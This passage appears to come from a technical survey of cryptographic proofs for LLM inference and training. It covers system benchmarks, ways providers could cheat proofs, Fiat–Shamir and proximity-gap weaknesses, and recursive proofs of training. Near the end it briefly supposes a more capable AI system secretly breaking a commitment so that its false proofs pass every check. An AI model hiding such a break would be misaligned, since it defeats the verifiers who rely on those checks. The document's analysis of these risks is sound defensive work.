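For a GPT-2 transcript of 512 tokens, zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token to generate the proof, close to DeepProve's rate, and 0.42 seconds to check the whole proof. Wang, Lou and colleagues state that zkAgent proves each token 767 times faster than zkGPT. That implies about 307 seconds per token for zkGPT, more than ten times the figure in the zkGPT paper for one inference. Longer texts and different hardware may explain the difference, but it makes the speedup hard to interpret. On a real coding task, zkAgent took 100 seconds to produce a proof.

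### Models with tens of billions of parameters

GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters. Solberg proves answers from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with roughly 32 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Proving takes 92.5 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one of 16,384.

At this size, the intermediate values no longer fit in memory. For the longer text, the prover commits to about 600 billion numbers, which would fill more than two terabytes. Sable avoids storing them by going through the model twice. The first time, it commits to each layer's values in turn and then discards them. The second time, it works backward from the output, recalculates each layer's values and proves that layer.

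The longer text also needs about 700 billion lookups, which creates a gap in the lookup argument described earlier. Sable calculates modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion. If a prover used the same false table entry u exactly p times, the fractions for that entry would add up to p/(X − u), which is zero modulo p, and the error would disappear from the equation. Sable therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 (about 1.07 billion), too few for any entry to appear p times, and checks each group separately.

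Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. The proofs are also large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg recommends the system for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights and works on a larger model. According to Solberg, it proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion per token. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. One H100, a data-centre GPU, processes about 111 tokens a second when proving 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together. By default, though, a FlashProve proof certifies only the token that follows the text, whereas Sable certifies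 every token of the answer.

### The cost compared with plain inference

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described proofs of inference as thousands of times slower than plain inference. Later figures are much lower, but each uses a different comparison. The figure for FlashProve comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). The figure for a small network comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which divided the proving time in a 2026 paper (0.6 seconds) by the inference time (0.008 seconds), a ratio of 75. The 2026 paper itself gives a blowup of about 1,000.

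| System | Model | Proving time compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | plain inference | thousands |
| zkCNN's method | a small network | one pass through the network | 75 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | reading the text on eight H100s in 8-bit floating point | 71–93 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | running the same tokens in Sable's own integer software | 41–50 |

Sable's ratio depends on which software the proof is compared with. In a separate test, Solberg's integer software took 1.24 seconds to read a 4,096-token prompt and produce the first token of an answer. An ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of the model took 0.46 seconds. A 92.5-second proof takes about 75 times as long as the integer software and 200 times as long as the floating-point version.

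How the proof compares with the answer also depends on whether the model reads or writes the tokens, because reading is much faster. With a single client, Solberg's software writes 27.5 tokens a second, so an answer of 4,096 tokens would take about 150 seconds, longer than the proof. With 32 clients, it writes 428.5 tokens a second in total, so 4,096 tokens use only about ten seconds of GPU time. For a busy server that mostly reads long prompts, the proof may take a hundred times as much computing time as the answer, or more. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

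These ratios leave out the accuracy that a model loses when it is converted to an integer program. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% higher for an 8-bit floating-point version. The top choice of Sable's version for the next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. Solberg traces about a third of Sable's loss to 8-bit rounding inside attention, and estimates that using wider numbers there would add 30 to 68% to the proving time. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

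### Proving only part of the work

Some systems save time by letting the client check only part of the calculation. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) produces a separate proof for each layer. The provider commits to the values that pass between layers, and the proofs for neighbouring layers refer to the same commitment, which ensures that the output of one layer is the input to the next. Several machines can prove different layers at the same time, and no machine needs enough memory for the whole model.

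NanoZK has proved complete Transformer blocks only at small sizes. Proving a block of width 128 took 94 seconds on a CPU, and at width 256 the program needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the figure of 68 seconds per block (about 14 minutes for all 12 blocks) is projected for a GPU, not measured. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also build the proof of a whole inference from smaller proofs, but they divide the inference by type of operation.

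Separate proofs for each layer allow an auditor to check only some of them. *NanoZK* proposes choosing the layers where an error would affect the output most. But a provider that can predict the choice can falsify the other layers without risk of detection. The paper acknowledges that full soundness requires checking every layer, and that an auditor who checks only some must choose them after the provider has committed to all the intermediate values.

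*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides TinyLlama, a small language model, into 47 pieces and commits to the values at every boundary. It then proves two fixed pieces and five chosen at random from the other 45. This took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds to prove all 47. If only one of the 45 pieces were false, the five samples would miss it eight times out of nine. A provider that replaced the whole model would falsify nearly all the pieces and almost certainly be caught.

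Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) present a much faster but less certain method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The provider builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate values and reveals only those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, building the tree takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. The method relies on the observation that neural networks which behave differently also have clearly different intermediate values. Several attempts to fake these values failed in the experiments, but a cleverer attack might still succeed. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for repeated audits, where a cheater has to avoid detection many times, and for providers that face penalties.

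Song uses sampling to avoid the integer version of the model. The provider runs its normal floating-point software, records the intermediate values, and then proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within the limits of rounding. With the default settings, a provider can omit just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic forms of cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, falsify far more than half. Lowering the limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increase the work of proving about 6.6 times.

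Pal and colleagues replace the proof with a test that the provider cannot see. The client encrypts its prompt in a form that the provider can process without reading it, and hides three extra tokens at random positions. It already knows the correct model's scores for these tokens. When Pal and colleagues ran the same tokens in batches of different sizes, the scores differed by at most 10.9, while one further training step changed them by at least 471. A provider that skips one random token of a 100-token prompt would still pass about 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues report that their second protocol, which adds noise, is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one pass of Llama-2-7B.

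### Two claims about very large models

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek as a fully provable version of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. The integer version takes up 2.5 terabytes, up from 680 gigabytes, and a single GPU runs it by loading one layer at a time from disk. However, the paper reports measurements only for individual components on a text of 24 tokens and gives no proving time for a complete answer.

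The likely reason is how long each component takes to prove. Proving one softmax took 39,456 seconds, about 11 hours. Proving one matrix product with some 88 million multiplications took 204,138 seconds, more than two days. About 95% of the matrix product's time went into the part of the proof that concerns the weights. The provider can reuse that part for later questions, but every new text of that length would still need about two and a half hours for this one product. Thaler's sum-check took 0.13 seconds for a product nearly a hundred times larger, although it did not have to hide or commit to the weights. The finished proofs are 32 to 36 kilobytes and take about a third of a second to check. ZK-DeepSeek shows that a provider can express each type of operation in DeepSeek-V3 as a proof, but not that anyone has proved an answer from the whole model.

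The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026. It wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. noze compared the announcement with the company's technical post, which reports tests of Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model with about 31 billion parameters, on a single H100. Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 tokens a second for four texts of 4,000. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 megabytes, and checking them takes 157 to 648 milliseconds.

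The post describes these as "alpha results". It does not give the proof system, the total proving time or the memory required. It claims 100 bits of security but includes no analysis that would let outsiders check this. As of 12 August, noze had found nothing public that would let a third party repeat the tests.

Sable makes Attestable's claimed speed more believable. Its code is public, and its model is about the same size as Attestable's. Solberg's timings give 41 tokens a second for one text of 16,384 tokens and 65 for four texts of 4,096, not far below Attestable's figures, though on a different GPU. But Sable's proofs are many times larger and slower to check, and they do not hide the weights. Attestable's claim that its proofs are small and quick to check is therefore the one that most needs independent confirmation.

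### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that an answer was computed with the committed weights. If the model is public, anyone can calculate Sable's commitment from the published weights, so the client also knows which model was used. If the weights are secret, the client knows only that the provider used the weights it committed to. A provider could commit to a small model, advertise it as a large one and give a valid proof for every answer. The commitment would still stop it from switching to other weights later. A certified test score, such as the one from Liang and colleagues, would give the client some evidence of the model's quality.

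In the running example, the client could use such a proof to check that an online service runs the weights behind the commitment cT. Like a test score, the proof would not show that R and D produced those weights.

An inference proof also does not measure how much work the provider did. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider can declare a larger model than it effectively runs and still prove its outputs. A stored answer satisfies the same equation as a new one, so if two clients ask the same question, the provider can send the second client the first client's answer and proof. Song's system prevents this by including a fresh number from the client in each statement. The provider can also have a small model write a draft and then run the large model over it once. If every token is the one the large model would have chosen, the proof passes, and the client gets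 the correct answer at a lower cost to the provider.

The certified integer model may also differ from the one that produced the answer. If a provider answers with its normal floating-point model, the integer version may rank another token higher at some point, and then even an honest provider cannot prove the answer. Song points out that this failure can leak information, because whether a proof is possible depends on the model's hidden values.

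A proof also covers only what its statement includes. Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept an answer that the provider cut short, treating it as a shorter answer, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where its rules required. Providers often add hidden instructions to the client's prompt. Song includes these instructions in the provider's commitment, so the provider cannot replace them unnoticed with ones that require less computation, such as instructions to reason less before answering.

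## When a false statement passes, and what soundness assumes about the prover

A DeepProve client receives the proof as a finished file, although the underlying sum-check protocol is an exchange of messages between prover and verifier. Designers remove this exchange with the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986 as a way to make digital signatures. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (CRYPTO 2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that, after this transform, the verifier of a standard GKR-based argument can accept a false statement.

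### A hash in place of the verifier

In the sum-check example, the client picked the point (3,5) after receiving the product C. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the developer gets the point by hashing the statement and every message it has sent so far. Anyone who reads the proof can repeat the hash. The developer cannot easily choose a false product to fit the point, because any change to the product changes the hash and therefore the point.

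But it can keep altering a false product until one passes. Modulo 97, where each attempt has about a 4% chance, this would take about 25 attempts, whereas a live client would probably catch the first one. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, studied a GKR-based proof system from Google and bounded the success of a prover that computes T hashes:

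> chance of a forgery ≤ T·ε + (9/2)·T²/2^κ

Here ε is the chance that a cheating prover gets lucky in any one round of the conversation, and κ is the length of the hash in bits. The first term accounts for repeated attempts, and the second for the chance that two inputs share a hash. Longfellow is designed for an ε below 2^−115 and uses a 256-bit hash, so a prover that computed 2^100 hashes would succeed with probability at most about 1 in 33,000. Three of the four reviewers work for Ligero Inc., and Longfellow uses a proof system called Ligero, so the review is less independent than its title suggests.

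Designers can also slow the search by requiring *grinding*. With each message, the prover must find a number that makes the hash begin with z zeros, which takes about 2^z attempts. An honest prover does this once per message, but a cheating prover must repeat it for every false transcript it tries.

The bound on forgeries treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary outside party that answers each new question with fresh random bits and each repeated question with the same answer as before. Pointcheval and Stern proved the Fiat–Shamir transform secure in this model. No real hash function is a random oracle, because a list of random answers to all possible questions would be astronomically long, while a real hash function is a short program.

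Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that this difference can matter by building schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Barak, and later Goldwasser and Kalai, found interactive protocols that become insecure under Fiat–Shamir whatever hash function replaces the verifier. But they designed these protocols to fail, and most cryptographers did not expect the problem to affect protocols in practical use.

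### A program that can compute the hash

Khovratovich and colleagues attacked the kind of protocol that a developer would use to keep its data private. The prover claims to know a witness w for which a circuit C, given the public input x, outputs y. It commits to w, and the first random point is

> r = h(digest of C, x, y, commitment to w)

The verifier compares the claimed output with the circuit's real output at this point only, and uses GKR to check the value there.

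A comparison at one point is enough if the circuit's output cannot depend on that point. It cannot if the point comes from a random oracle, because the oracle has no short description and no circuit can contain it. But a circuit can contain a real hash function and the commitment scheme, so it can compute r. Khovratovich and colleagues construct a circuit that does this and produces an output that differs from y but agrees with it at r. The remaining steps of GKR cannot reveal the difference, since they concern only the value at r. The false row (33, 51) passed Freivalds' check for the same reason, as the developer knew in advance that r would be 10.

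Switching to another hash function does not prevent the attack, because an attacker can build a new circuit around the new function. The attack works for every hash function and every commitment scheme, provided the proof system accepts circuits deep enough to compute both. Its basic form breaks *adaptive* soundness, which is soundness against a prover who may choose the circuit after learning which hash function the verifier uses. Khovratovich and colleagues also give versions with a fixed circuit that does not depend on the hash function, but these either need a very deep circuit or rely on further assumptions.

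The paper's second theorem shows that a client can't protect itself just by refusing programs that involve hashing. For almost any circuit C, an attacker can build another circuit that computes the same function and then prove any output it likes for that circuit. If the developer in the running example writes the program for R, it could write one that gives the same weights as an honest version on every dataset but lets the developer certify false weights. The client could not detect this by testing the program, so it would have to inspect the code or write the program itself.

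### Replies and repairs

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, called the affected situations "still highly contrived" in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), but wrote that the result makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible. In a mailing-list discussion, *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, one contributor thought the attack might break nothing in current use as long as people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, but was sarcastic about the chance that everyone would.

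The attacking circuit is artificial, but circuits that contain the hash function are common. In a *recursive* proof, the prover shows that a verifier accepted an earlier proof, and that verifier has to compute the hash. Kadianakis (2025) writes in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that modern zkEVMs, which prove the processing of transactions on Ethereum, combine many circuits through recursion. Each team does this in its own way.

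The attack also depends on the prover not having to commit to every intermediate value, which is GKR's main advantage for machine learning. Khovratovich and colleagues propose keeping the circuit too weak to compute the hash. Designers can use a deeper hash function, or have the prover commit to some intermediate values so that only shallow stretches of the circuit remain between them. Provers for language models already commit to the results of softmax and activation functions, and the stretches in between are mostly matrix products, which should make the published attack harder to apply to them. Khovratovich and colleagues say it is still an open question whether any of these countermeasures is secure.

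Polyhedra, which develops a GKR prover called Expander, added mitigations after the three researchers warned it. Cascudo and colleagues list three defences in Longfellow. Its designers built it for a specific computation that does not include the hash, and chose a hash function with more depth and more gates than the circuit. Longfellow also appends a long string of zeros to the data before hashing, in proportion to the length of the transcript, which makes the hash still harder for a circuit to compute. Making the hash deeper than the circuit would be much harder for a whole training run, because the computation gets deeper with every step.

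### What even an all-powerful prover cannot do

A protocol is *unconditionally* sound if its error bound holds against every prover, however powerful. It is *computationally* sound if the bound holds only for provers that cannot solve some hard problem. Interactive GKR is unconditionally sound when the verifier knows the circuit and all its inputs. Its error bounds, such as 48/p for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product, depend only on how often two different polynomials can agree, which no prover can change.

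This guarantee holds only if the client takes part live and makes each random choice after receiving the prover's previous message. The prover must not be able to predict those choices, so a weak random number generator or a break-in at the client's computer would defeat the protocol. A third party, such as a regulator, cannot rely on the record of the conversation, because the client and the developer could have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

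The client must also know D and W0, because GKR ends with a claim about the inputs that the client has to check. Reading them once takes far less work than training, but it leaves the developer with no trade secrets. Quantised arithmetic gives the client more to read. If the developer supplies the quotients and remainders from every rounding step, it must send the values themselves, because a short commitment to them would bring back a hardness assumption.

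Longer computations also require more rounds of interaction between the parties. Checking one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product takes 12 rounds. A training run of a million steps with a thousand such products in each would take 12 billion rounds if the parties checked the products one after another. At ten milliseconds a round, this would last almost four years. The developer could shorten it by sending intermediate weights openly and proving several stretches of training at once.

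Hiding the data or removing the conversation makes the proof depend on assumptions:

| Type of proof | What the verifier relies on | How a powerful prover could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, inputs known | its own unpredictable choices | only by luck, with a fixed small probability |
| Interactive, inputs committed | its own choices and a binding commitment | open the commitment to other data |
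| Non-interactive, inputs known | a hash that behaves like a random oracle | search for a favourable hash, or exploit its structure |
| Non-interactive, inputs committed (SNARK) | the hash and the commitment | either of the last two methods |

All four also rely on correct software. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes a verifier that left two of the prover's messages out of a hash. This error let a prover forge a proof of any statement until the maintainers fixed it in 2023.

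### Commitments and the limit of Gentry and Wichs

A short commitment cannot bind a prover with unlimited computing power, because that prover could find a second dataset with the same Merkle root. The client relies on this search being infeasible in practice.

With commitments based on elliptic curves, the client relies on a different problem being hard. KZG, a common polynomial commitment named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, hides a secret number s in a list of public points on a curve. The commitment to a polynomial f is the curve point that corresponds to f(s). Anyone who learned s could replace f with any other polynomial that has the same value at s. If s were 5, for example, 2 + 3X and 7 + 2X would have the same commitment, because both equal 17 at 5. Finding s from the public points is a form of the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known fast solution on ordinary computers.

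A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute discrete logarithms. It could then open KZG commitments to false values and break the row commitments in Hyrax. No comparable quantum attack on hash functions is known, which is one reason Ethereum's developers plan to rely on hash-based proofs in the long run.

In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs found a limit to what anyone can prove about SNARKs. An assumption is *falsifiable* if an efficient test can recognise a successful attack on it. For example, the assumption that nobody can factor certain large numbers is falsifiable, because multiplying the factors confirms the attack. The assumption that nobody can forge a proof for a given SNARK is generally not falsifiable, because recognising a forgery requires knowing that the statement is false, which can mean ruling out every possible witness.

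Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues summarise a result by Gentry and Wichs as showing that a succinct non-interactive argument requires non-falsifiable assumptions when the problems it covers are sufficiently expressive and hard on average. More precisely, Gentry and Wichs ruled out the usual kind of security proof, which treats any successful forger as a black box and turns it into an attack on the underlying assumption. They did not show that SNARKs are insecure, and their result is consistent with security proofs in the random oracle model, because that model is an idealisation.

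The limit matters less when there is no hidden witness. Researchers have built non-interactive proofs for deterministic computations from standard assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems. Using such a proof in the running example would require D and W0 to be public. Khovratovich and colleagues see their attack as another reason to work on these proofs, and they ask whether the proofs can become practical.

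### The conjectures behind hash-based proofs

A hash-based proof uses Merkle roots and error-correcting codes instead of elliptic curves. The prover encodes its data as the values of a polynomial at many points, called a *Reed–Solomon code*, and commits to these values with a Merkle root. The verifier opens a few of them at random. It needs to know that the committed values are close to a valid encoding, meaning they differ from one in at most a fraction δ of places.

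If the values differ from every valid encoding in more than a fraction δ of places, k random checks miss all the differences with probability at most (1 − δ)^k. A larger δ therefore allows fewer checks and a shorter proof. How large δ can safely be depends on the *rate* ρ, the length of the data divided by the length of its encoding. The table gives the limits for a rate of 1/2. The last column counts the checks needed to bring this probability down to 2^−100, usually called 100 bits of security:

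| Limit on δ | Value for ρ = 1/2 | Checks for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding, (1 − ρ)/2 | 25% | 241 |
| Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ | 29.3% | 200 |
| Capacity, 1 − ρ | 50% | 100 |

Mathematicians had proved security up to the Johnson bound, but many designers set their parameters closer to capacity, relying on conjectures about *proximity gaps*. A verifier saves work by combining several encodings at random and testing them together. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the property roughly this way. If enough combinations f + z·g are close to the code, then f and g are close to it too. The conjectures extended this property almost to capacity.

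In November 2025, several papers showed that it does not extend that far. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures, including one behind the recent proof system WHIR, and proposed weaker replacements. They also proved that a strong enough version of the property would solve an old problem in coding theory, how to find all the valid encodings near a damaged one. This suggests that the remaining questions will be hard to settle.

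The results proven up to the Johnson bound still hold, and the range between that bound and the refuted region remains undecided. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that designers who move just outside the refuted region need proofs 2–3% larger. Those who want proven security need proofs about twice as large, which matches the table, where the Johnson bound requires 200 checks instead of 100. The prover's work hardly changes in either case.

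A system that makes 100 checks at this rate had 100 bits of security under the old conjecture, but only about 50 bits are proven. The loss from known attacks is smaller than this gap and varies between systems. Kadianakis writes that an advertised 100 bits "might actually be 80", which would mean a forgery takes about a millionth of the computation. *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) describes attacks on systems that store their data in a small field and draw their random numbers from a larger one, and reports that these attacks affect parameters in practical use.

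Work in 2026 has moved the boundary from both sides. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gives a simple counterexample for a type of code over prime fields, at a distance from capacity that shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as the code length n grows. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) claims bounds past the Johnson limit for some codes. A September preprint, *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026), goes further and claims positive results over prime fields at any fixed distance from capacity, provided the code is long enough. This claim is compatible with Krachun's counterexamples, which come ever closer to capacity as the code grows. Even if Jeronimo's proof is correct, the required length may exceed the lengths that real systems use.

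Designers have begun to ask for proven security. Kadianakis set zkEVM teams targets of 100 provable bits by the end of May 2026, and 128 provable bits with final proofs of at most 300 kibibytes by the end of the year. Longfellow's parameters already rely only on proven results. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the questions that remain for the Proximity Prize, which the Ethereum Foundation offers for settling the conjectures.

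### A prover that knows more than the verifier

Extra computing power is the easier advantage to plan for. As long as the first term dominates the bound for Longfellow, a prover that can compute a million times more hashes than expected raises the bound by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits. Designers can compensate with a larger field, a longer hash and more checks.

They cannot plan in the same way for a prover with better mathematics. The main evidence for a hardness assumption is that experts have tried to break it and failed. Their failure is only weak evidence about what an AI system that is better at mathematics could do. If such a system found a fast way to break a commitment and kept it secret, its false proofs would pass every check, and the verifier would have no reason to suspect them. Experts can be wrong about such assumptions. Engineers had built working systems on the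 proximity conjectures before anyone found the counterexamples.

A verifier in this position can make fewer assumptions. If it asks its own random questions, it doesn't need to trust Fiat–Shamir, and if it receives the inputs openly, it doesn't need to trust the commitment. But if the data must stay secret, the commitment remains a weak point for as long as anyone relies on it. A client that wants to use cD in a dispute ten years later needs the commitment to withstand any progress in mathematics and computing made by then.

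The proximity conjectures are now also a test of how far people can use mathematics from a more capable source. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) invited people to set AI agents to work on one of these problems. Deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security but, according to the announcement, fully reach it only if the conjectures hold. The agents try to raise the proven security level for one particular code. They submit their proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and a small program called the Lean kernel checks every step. Because the kernel reads the entire proof instead of sampling it, this check needs no hardness assumption, however capable the agent is. A separate program confirms that the agent has proved the agreed theorem and not an easier one.

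## Proving every step of a training run

An inference proof covers one pass through a network, while a proof of the training claim R(D, W0, s) = WT may have to cover a million steps, each starting from the weights that the previous step produced. In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues introduced the zero-knowledge proof of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and built one for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. On a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, training took about one second and the proof took 518 seconds, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. The prover also spent 3,690 seconds checking the data, but it can reuse those checks for other models trained on the same records. Part of the slowdown comes from the finite-field arithmetic that the proof requires, which raised the training time to 11.5 seconds.

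### One gradient step

Networks with several layers need a longer calculation for each step. An example is a network with two inputs, two hidden values and one output. Both rows of its first weight matrix U are (1, −1), and its output weights are v = (2, 1). One training example has the input x = (1, 2) and the correct answer 5.

1. *Forward pass.* The program computes xU = (3, −3), and ReLU turns this into (3, 0). The output is 3·2 + 0·1 = 6, so the error is 1.
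2. *Backward pass.* The program works out the *gradient*, which gives for each weight how fast the loss (here half the squared error) grows as that weight grows. For v, this is the error times the hidden values, or (3, 0). For the hidden values, it is the error times v, or (2, 1). ReLU had set the second hidden value to zero, so only the first one counts, which leaves (2, 0). Multiplying by the inputs gives the gradient for U, with the rows (2, 0) and (4, 0).
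3. *Weight update.* The program subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. With a multiple of 0.01, called the learning rate, v becomes (1.97, 1) and U gets the rows (0.98, −1) and (0.96, −1).

For the same input, the new weights give 5.71, which is closer to 5.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, so the prover can use sum-check on it. Each layer needs one matrix product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of its weights and one for the gradient it passes to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass. The backward products use transposed matrices, but transposing a matrix only swaps the row and column variables of its multilinear extension, so one commitment can serve for both the matrix and its transpose.

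ReLU affects both passes. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, prove the two uses together. For each value z that enters ReLU, the prover supplies its absolute value z′ and a bit b, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Write a for ReLU's output, g for the gradient that arrives from the next layer and h for the gradient that ReLU passes back. Then

> z = z′(2b − 1),  a = z′b,  h = gb

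In the example, z = −3 gives z′ = 3 and b = 0, so a = 0, and the incoming gradient of 1 becomes 0. The verifier picks a random r and combines the three equations into one check by multiplying the second by r and the third by r², then adding all three. The prover must also show that b is a bit and that z′ lies in a permitted range of non-negative numbers. Otherwise the prover could claim z′ = −3 and b = 1, and the negative value would pass through ReLU unchanged.

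Rounding does more damage in training than in inference, because the changes to the weights are so small. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient 0.07, so a weight should change by 0.0007. At a scale of 1,000, the program multiplies 10 by 70 and divides by 1,000, which gives 0.7. If it rounds down, the weight does not move, however many such steps follow. ZKAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, rounds to the nearest whole number instead. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder m such that

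> 2·700 + 1,000 = 2·1,000·q + m, with 0 ≤ m < 2,000

This gives q = 1 and m = 400, so the weight changes by 0.001. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest number improved accuracy by up to 11%. A finer scale also improves accuracy, but it needs larger lookup tables. Proving a step on one image with the image classifier MobileNet v2 took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 2^12 and 328 seconds at 2^15, so the time nearly doubled with each additional bit.

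The proof must also show that the step used the right examples. In ZKAudit, the developer commits to each example separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order. Public random numbers then determine the training order, so the developer cannot choose which examples come first.

### One proof for the whole run

With a separate proof for every step, the client would have to store and check a million of them. Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combines them into one by recursion. Write c(t) for the commitment to the weights after step t. In simplified form, the proof π(t) makes the following claim:

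> The prover knows weights W(t−1) and W(t), a batch of examples and a proof π(t−1) such that
> W(t−1) and W(t) match the commitments c(t−1) and c(t),
> the batch comes from the committed dataset,
> one gradient step on this batch turns W(t−1) into W(t), and
> the verifier would accept π(t−1).

The proof for step 1,000 covers that step and confirms that the proof for step 999 is valid. The proof for step 999 covers its own step and confirms the proof for step 998, and so on back to W0, so the client checks only the last proof.

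Kaizen first proves the gradient step with a GKR-style protocol, which is fast for matrix products, whereas a direct implementation would put the entire gradient step and the check of the previous proof into one large circuit. The recursive part then only has to confirm that a verifier would accept the gradient-step proof, which takes far less computation than the gradient step. Checking values against the polynomial commitments would still take a lot of computation inside a circuit, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed commitments that let the prover merge such checks from different steps.

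In tests, Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step of a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with a batch size of 16. This was 24 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and needed 27 times less additional memory. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. The parties don't have to fix the number of steps in advance, because the developer has a complete proof after each step. In the running example, the client could ask for a proof every 10,000 steps and pay in instalments.

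Like other recursive proofs, Kaizen's needs a circuit that computes the hash function. The attack by Khovratovich and colleagues requires such a circuit, so the client should inspect the circuit or get it from someone other than the developer.

### What a million steps would cost

At 15 minutes a step, one machine would need about 28.5 years to prove a million steps. Proving a single pass through 50,000 images, 16 per step, would take 33 days. Liang and colleagues list a further 218 seconds per step for Kaizen's commitments, which would raise the time for a million steps to about 35 years.

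Abbaszadeh and colleagues also tested a tree-shaped recursion, in which the prover can merge the proofs of neighbouring stretches of training until a single proof remains. The developer could therefore finish the ordinary training run first, then shorten the proving time by having different machines prove different steps. With 1,000 machines, proving a million steps would take about ten days, plus the time to merge the proofs, though the total computing time would not fall. The developer would also have to save the weights after every step, which would take about 40 terabytes at four bytes per weight, or recompute them when needed. These estimates are for a version of VGG-11 with only about a twelfth as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

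The speeds reported for other systems are very different. The last column of the table shows each reported time multiplied by a million, assuming one machine and ignoring any speedups or slowdowns in a run that long.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | A million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 15 min | 28.5 years |
| ZKAudit (scale 2^15) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters, one image | 328 s | 10.4 years |
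| SUMMER | recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 s | 2.2 years |
| zkDL | eight-layer network, 10 million parameters, 64 images | under 1 s | under 12 days |
| zkLoRA | OPT-13B, 13 billion parameters, one text | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 25 years |

The rows describe different amounts of work. VGG-11, for example, is a convolutional network. It applies each weight at many positions in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per weight than a network that uses each weight once.

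*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025), the closest successor to Kaizen in the table, proves the training of a recurrent network, which reads a text piece by piece and carries a memory from one piece to the next. It uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs of all steps. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check, again regardless of the length of the run.

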